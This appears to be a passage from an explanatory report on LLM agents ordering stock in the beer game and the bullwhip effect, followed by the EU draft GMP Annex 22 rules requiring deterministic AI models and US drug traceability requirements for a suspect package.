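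| Players | Mean, not shared | Median, not shared | Mean, shared | Median, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| People, UTD study | 8,434 | 20.5 | 4,347 | 17.6 |
| People, UW-Madison study | 1,148 | 30.9 | 4,647 | 19.8 |

The typical GPT-4.1 agent ordered about as erratically as the typical person, but the means differ enormously because a few people placed huge orders. In the UW-Madison study, sharing stock levels lowered the median by a third but quadrupled the mean, so whether it helped depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. For GPT-5, sharing lowered the median only slightly but halved the mean, which suggests it mainly prevented the worst games. A buyer of such a system should ask the seller for the results of the worst runs as well as the average.

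The agreement rates used for bank agents would be less useful here because they ignore the size of a disagreement. An order of 12 cases instead of 11 hardly matters, but it would count the same as an order of 300.

### Why a deterministic rule still amplifies demand

If a model plays the same game 30 times and gets 30 different results, making it deterministic would give the company one of those results every time, and that result could be a bad one.

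The bullwhip effect also occurs without any randomness in the decisions. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, studied a retailer that follows a fixed rule. Every week it calculates a target, equal to L times the average demand of the last p weeks, and orders enough to bring its stock, including beer already on the way, up to that target. L is the lead time. The order therefore replaces last week's sales and adds any change in the target:

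qₜ = (1 + L/p) Dₜ₋₁ − (L/p) Dₜ₋ₚ₋₁

Here qₜ is the order in week t, and Dₜ₋₁ is the demand of the week before. The last term is the demand that has just dropped out of the average. If demand in different weeks is independent, the variances of the two terms add up:

Var(q) / Var(D) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a lead time of 2 and a five-week average, the retailer's orders have 2.12 times the variance of its sales. A longer average reduces the effect, and a longer lead time increases it.

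In Chen and colleagues' chapter, an order placed at the end of week t arrives at the start of week t + L, so L = 2 leaves only one full week between order and delivery. If two full weeks pass, L is 3 and the ratio rises to 2.92. The formula is exact when the target is a simple multiple of average demand, but gives a minimum if the retailer also holds safety stock based on its recent forecasting errors. It assumes that the retailer can return surplus beer at no cost when the rule gives a negative order, though simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that this makes little difference.

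The standard beer game has a single jump in demand instead of random changes, but one can apply the same rule to it. Suppose demand has been four cases for a long time and then rises to eight, and all four firms use L = 2 and p = 5. Their largest orders are:

| Firm | Calculation | Largest order |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 1.4 × 8 − 0.4 × 4 | 9.6 |
| Wholesaler | 1.4 × 9.6 − 0.4 × 4 | 11.8 |
| Distributor | 1.4 × 11.8 − 0.4 × 4 | 15.0 |
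| Factory | 1.4 × 15.0 − 0.4 × 4 | 19.4 |

Every firm has followed its rule exactly, and a rerun would give the same numbers, yet the factory still brews more than twice what customers want. This matters for language models because the newer ones often used this kind of order-up-to rule, as Long and colleagues noted in their 2025 article.

The bullwhip effect disappears under a different fixed rule, in which the retailer never changes its target and so orders exactly what it sold. But after a lasting rise in demand, more of the stock counted toward that target is always in transit and less is on the shelf, so the retailer may run out. Jiang and colleagues also tested a rule that follows recent demand and found no statistically significant bullwhip effect. Their rule caps the size of orders, which may explain the difference, and their test counted how often the variance rose from one firm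 to the next, not how much it rose.

### What random variation adds at each firm

A language model adds its own variation to the variation from the rule. In 30 runs of Qwen-3 4B with identical demand, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew over the weeks, because an order that is slightly too large changes the next week's stock, so the agent makes a different decision. Long and colleagues call this growth in the differences between runs "agent bullwhip".

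They also analysed it mathematically, for firms that use an order-up-to rule with a weighted forecast. If λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order and θ is the multiple of the forecast that the firm wants in stock, each firm multiplies the variance it receives from below by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

Each firm also adds variance of its own. If the agent sets its target too high one week, it orders too much that week and correspondingly less the next, so a random error in the target affects two orders. A variance of σ² in the target therefore adds 2σ² to the variance of the orders, and each firm further up the chain multiplies that by Γ.

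With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The next table applies this to a chain where customer demand has a variance of 1 and randomness adds a variance of 1 to each agent's target.

| Firm | Minimum variance from customer demand | Minimum variance from the agents themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Wholesaler | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Distributor | 17.6 | 20.7 |
| Factory | 45.7 | 55.9 |

Making the agents deterministic would remove the variance in the right-hand column but not the left-hand one. In this example, that would eliminate more than half of the factory's variance, but its orders would still vary 46 times as much as customer demand, which is a serious problem. The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Four copies of one model may well misread a situation in the same way, which could make the true figure higher or lower.

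Long and colleagues asked the model for 10 or 100 answers for every order and took the most common one, but this did not reduce the spread between runs, shown in the right-hand column. They conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy, so more answers only repeat the same faulty reasoning. Another reason may be that, by the formula, even a little remaining variation grows on its way up the chain.

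Training worked much better. The researchers let Qwen-3 4B play many games and adjusted it towards the decisions that led to lower costs. Afterwards its orders hardly varied between runs, and its average cost fell by 40%. But this worked only when all four agents learned together from the costs of the whole chain. When each firm trained its own model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Independent companies rarely show each other their costs, so in most real chains each firm would have to train on its own.

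### From the game to a real warehouse

The students were undergraduates, although the paper claims at one point that agents can exceed "human experts". Companies usually leave routine orders to software that applies a formula, which is harder to beat than a class playing the game for an afternoon. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared language models with such formulas on more than 1,000 inventory problems, some based on real demand. A combination of the two did better than either alone. In a separate classroom experiment, people who received a model's recommendations earned higher profits on average than people or models working alone.

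The models may also have already known the game. Long and colleagues' prompt names it, and teachers and textbook writers have discussed its jump in demand from four cases to eight for decades. A model that recognises the game could do better than it would with an unfamiliar product.

The game is also much simpler than a real supply chain. Chen and colleagues list five causes of the bullwhip effect: forecasting, lead times, ordering in batches, shortages and price changes. The standard game includes only the first two, with one product and one supplier per firm. In a real shortage, buyers order more than they need because they expect to receive only part of each order, and an agent might learn to do the same. The GPT-5 and Llama 4 generation of models is also no longer the newest, so the exact costs are a poor guide to what a company would get today. The amplification is the result most likely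 to carry over, because the formulas do not depend on the model and the bullwhip effect occurs in real companies.

A spending limit would be harder to apply in a real company than the results suggest. In the 25-week games, the researchers set it at twice the total customer demand, which they knew because they had chosen it. A company has to guess what demand will be. If it sets the limit too high, the limit will not stop a disastrous order, and if it sets it too low, shelves will stay empty when demand really doubles. A more cautious design would resemble the bank's payment gate. A formula would calculate the normal order, and the agent could propose a change and give a reason, such as a promotion next week. A buyer would have to approve any order above a set size.

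Even with complete logs, it would be hard to find out what went wrong. If the factory's warehouse fills with unwanted beer, the factory's records show only that the distributor ordered it. An auditor would need the logs of all four companies to trace the surplus to one oversized order at the retailer.

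## Medicine manufacturing rules that require deterministic models

For most prescription medicines sold in the United States, the law already requires the kind of records that would let an auditor trace goods through four companies, but it does not regulate the software that companies use to make decisions about those goods. Under a draft EU rule for medicine factories, manufacturers should not use an AI model for critical work unless identical inputs give identical outputs, a restriction that none of the main bank rules includes.

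### What the draft allows

Government inspectors check medicine factories against a set of standards called good manufacturing practice (GMP). Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) worked with PIC/S, an international association of inspectorates, to draft a new annex on AI to the EU's GMP guidelines. The annex, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers machine-learning models in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

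A model in such an application has to be static and deterministic. It is static if all its parameters are final, so it no longer learns in use. It is deterministic if it gives identical outputs "when given identical inputs". A model can meet one condition without the other. A language model with frozen weights is static, but on an ordinary server it isn't deterministic. A model that retrains itself every night isn't static, though it could give the same answer to the same input until the next retraining.

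The draft then specifies that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". When they are used in non-critical applications, qualified staff must be responsible for making sure the outputs suit their purpose.

The word "should" marks this as guidance, but inspectors judge factories by it. The EU has turned much of the equivalent guidance for veterinary medicines into binding law. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* reports that those rules, which also cover computerised systems, have used "shall" since 16 July 2026.

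Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February, EMA (2026) expected to publish the final text by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari published in Pharmaceutical Online on 4 November, still describes the text as a consultation draft.

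### Why a factory might want identical outputs

The draft gives no reason for requiring identical outputs, but its other provisions suggest some. A patient can't tell by looking at a tablet whether it contains the right dose, and one batch may reach thousands of people. The manufacturer therefore has to show that a model works before using it, by formally testing it on data that wasn't used to develop it. The result is useful only if the production line runs the same model that passed, so the model must be static. Determinism also lets the manufacturer check a software update by rerunning the stored test data, because any changed output shows that the update affected the model.

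Validation is possible without determinism, though. Drug laboratories routinely use measuring methods whose results vary slightly between measurements, and they validate these methods by measuring the variation and setting a limit on it. A manufacturer could validate a nondeterministic model in the same way by running each test case many times.

Even a deterministic model could accept a tablet in one photograph and reject the same tablet in another, because lighting and position differ slightly between photographs.

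### A model that inspects tablets

Suppose a factory wants a model to examine photographs of tablets and recommend whether to release the batch. The steps in this example follow the draft, but the figures are invented. Trained inspectors now catch 95% of defective tablets and wrongly reject 1% of good ones. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so these rates become the acceptance criteria. Before testing starts, an expert in the process approves the criteria and a description of the model's task. The developers who train the model must never have had access to the test photographs.

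| | Model rejects | Model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 defective tablets | 485 | 15 |
| 10,000 good tablets | 80 | 9,920 |

The model catches 97% of the defective tablets and wrongly rejects 0.8% of the good ones, so it beats the inspectors on both measures. With this many tablets, the factory can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is above 95%.

The test data must also include enough examples of each subgroup, such as each type of defect. Suppose only 20 of the defective tablets had the wrong imprint, which could mean that another drug has got into the batch, and the model caught all 20. A model that catches only 86% of such tablets would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 (0.86²⁰). To show a detection rate of at least 95% with the usual 95% confidence, the factory would need 59 of these tablets and no misses (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%).

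In production, the model classifies each tablet and gives a confidence score. If the score is too low, it marks the tablet "undecided", and an inspector examines it. Ordinary code recommends holding the batch if the model rejects more than 1.5% of the tablets or finds a single wrong imprint. The final decision belongs to the Qualified Person, an expert who must certify every batch under EU law, and even a deterministic model could not take over that role.

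The factory has to keep the test plan, the test photographs, a log of who had access to them and, where relevant, the tablets themselves. During the test, the system records its confidence scores and the features that led to each decision. A heat map, for instance, can show whether the model rejected a tablet because of a crack or a shadow. The draft requires these scores and features only for the test, not for the tablets the factory later sells.

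Other parts of the guidelines cover batch records. The current Annex 11, which dates from 2011 and covers computerised systems, advises manufacturers to consider an automatic log of changes and deletions, called an audit trail. A system that records batch releases should let only a Qualified Person certify them, with an electronic signature. A proposed revision would strengthen the controls on audit trails, signatures and data integrity, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. Factories must keep a batch's documents for one year after it expires or five years after its certification, whichever is longer. A factory that wants to explain why the model accepted a particular tablet should also store the photograph, the score and the model version.

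Once the model is in use, the factory must document any change to the model, the camera or the tablets, and decide whether to repeat the test. Even a new coating colour could require repeating the test.

The draft also lets a factory test a model less thoroughly if the model only advises a human operator, but the factory must then monitor the operator's training and consistency and keep records of the reviews. For critical work, someone may have to check every output. Bhandari describes how such checks failed at one of his clients, where an AI tool rated incident reports by risk and the quality team approved each rating. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile factory, and it rated every incident at a packaging site as low or medium risk because the reports lacked the words it was trained on. Each rating looked plausible on its own, and reviewers found the error only when they compared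 several months of ratings by site. Rerunning individual reports probably wouldn't have exposed it, since the tool was consistently wrong. The draft's requirement to monitor whether inputs still resemble the test data is better suited to catching such an error.

### Objections to the draft

ISPE (2025), a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, asked the drafters to allow language models and other probabilistic models in critical work if manufacturers evaluate them rigorously. It also objected to dividing all applications into critical and non-critical, because international guidance on quality risk treats risk as a matter of degree. Because the draft does not define a "direct impact", ISPE expects some companies to apply the rules too cautiously. For example, a model that summarises incident reports for the Qualified Person could count as either critical or non-critical.

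ISPE would also rather have software alert experts to unusual results than have people review every output. Bhandari's case partly supports this, because people who checked every output missed a pattern that a simple comparison between sites revealed.

Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)*, asks whether companies hold AI and people to the same standard. The question is a fair challenge to the demand for identical outputs. The draft accepts that a human operator's judgments vary, as long as the factory monitors their consistency, and a factory could monitor a model's consistency too. The challenge is weaker against the requirement for static models, because a model that changes in use may no longer perform as it did in the test.

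EMA has not yet decided how to respond. In February, when industry associations asked for language models to be allowed in critical applications, regulators said they had no position on the request. In a May interview, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said the drafters would consider basing the rules on a model's impact on quality and safety instead of on whether it is deterministic (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

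EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* include how far guardrails (checks that stop or contain bad outputs) can prevent invented data, and whether some critical decisions are too risky for any combination of guardrails and human oversight. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), a representative of the drug makers' federation EFPIA was to lead the session on adaptive and probabilistic models.

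The FDA relies on human review instead of banning models that can give different outputs for the same input. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes Michael Davis, acting head of the agency's drug centre, as saying that an expert from the manufacturer's quality unit must review and authorise any output from an AI agent before anyone acts on it. The article points out that this leaves open how thorough the review must be. An agent saves little time if staff have to repeat its work.

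### Whether a deterministic language model would comply

Suppose the factory uses a small open language model to rate incident reports and runs it on Vosti, the engine with a machine-checked proof of determinism. As long as the hardware and software stay the same, the model meets the draft's definitions of static and deterministic. But the draft excludes all language models. The manufacturer could argue that they are excluded only for breaking the rule on identical outputs, so a model that satisfies the rule should be exempt. An inspector might well disagree. IFPMA (2026), a global federation of drug makers, lists dynamic, probabilistic and generative AI as separate exclusions. Under the current wording, the model would probably not be allowed.

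The same wording could exclude models that the drafters meant to allow. An image classifier running on a GPU has the same rounding as a language model, so its score for a tablet may shift slightly with the number of photographs it processes at once. The draft does not specify whether "identical outputs" refers to scores or only to the final classification.

Even if the draft did not exclude language models by name, making them deterministic would not resolve every concern behind it. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes three other conflicts. A manufacturer doesn't know what text a language model was trained on, so it may be unable to prove that the test data was new to the model. The model's explanations come after the fact, and its probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true.

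The draft lets manufacturers collect test data after training has ended, which can solve the first problem. A model released last year cannot have learned from an incident report written this month. The problem with explanations is harder to solve, because the factory could test the model's stated reasons by changing details in a report, as in the bakery's case, but the results would be only partial evidence.

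The factory can address the third problem by comparing the model's probabilities with its results on the test data. If the model is right in 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 90%, those probabilities are useful. This matters especially for a deterministic model, because repeated runs don't show how close a choice was. If "low risk" has a probability of 51% and "high risk" 49%, greedy decoding selects "low risk" every time. A confidence threshold would send the report to a person instead.

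The factory would also have to control the hardware. Labels changed when Suzuki switched GPUs, so replacing a GPU would count as a change that might require a new test.

### One suspect package in the United States

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 regulates the movement of packages but not the models companies use, so a company may handle the required records with staff, ordinary code or a language model. Most packages of prescription medicine must carry a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date, all readable from a barcode. When a package changes owner, the seller sends the buyer an electronic record of the transaction.

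Suppose a pharmacy receives 40 bottles of lisinopril, and one bottle's serial number is missing from the wholesaler's file. The bottle might be counterfeit or stolen, or the file might be incomplete.

| Step | What the Act requires | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quarantine | The pharmacy keeps the bottle apart from stock it can sell | Block the serial number in the stock system and alert staff, who move the bottle |
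| 2. Investigation | The pharmacy promptly investigates with its trading partners | Compare the file with the order and ask the wholesaler for a correction |
| 3. Verification | The pharmacy checks the identifier; the manufacturer normally has 24 hours to answer a request | Send the request and match the reply to the bottle |
| 4. Official request | If the FDA investigates and asks for transaction records, the pharmacy normally has two business days | Find and assemble the records |
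| 5. Decision | The pharmacy clears the bottle or determines that it is illegitimate | Summarise the evidence for the pharmacist, who decides |
| 6. Notice | If the bottle is illegitimate, the pharmacy tells the FDA and its immediate trading partners within 24 hours | Draft the notices for approval |
| 7. Retention | The pharmacy keeps transaction and investigation records for at least six years | File the records with a log of its own actions |

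If all 40 bottles were suspect, the pharmacy would have to verify at least four, because the minimum is three packages or 10%, whichever is greater.

The serial-number comparison is best done by ordinary code. An agent would be more useful in the second step, where it might work out from an email that the wholesaler had split the order between two files. But the agent could reach different conclusions on different runs. It could also stop too early when the manufacturer confirms the number, since counterfeiters can copy a genuine serial number onto a fake bottle. A gate should therefore keep the bottle in quarantine until the pharmacist approves its release.

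The Act requires records of the investigation but does not specifically require them to include an agent's inputs, tool calls or model version. A pharmacy could have a full trace of the bottle but be unable to explain, three years later, why its agent recommended clearing it.

Rules on models and rules on records also address different failures. If the European factory exported its tablets to the United States and its model missed a wrong imprint, the faulty tablets would leave in bottles with genuine serial numbers and pass every identifier check on the way to the pharmacy. Annex 22 cannot stop a counterfeit bottle, because the bottle never goes past the factory's cameras.

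A restriction on models can prevent harm before a medicine leaves the factory, but it may need revision as the technology changes. EMA was reconsidering its exclusion of language models within a year of publishing it. The American Act can apply to a pharmacy's language model without amendment, because its duties do not depend on how the pharmacy reaches a decision. But the Act often takes effect late, since patients elsewhere may already have taken tablets from similar bottles by the time a pharmacist notices a suspect one.

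In a recall, the manufacturer would need both sets of records. If the factory discovers in June that a camera installed in March made its model miss wrong imprints, it can identify the affected lots from its change records and batch documents. The American transaction records show which wholesalers and pharmacies bought packages from those lots. These records do not cover sales to patients, so each pharmacy would have to find the patients' names in its own prescription files.
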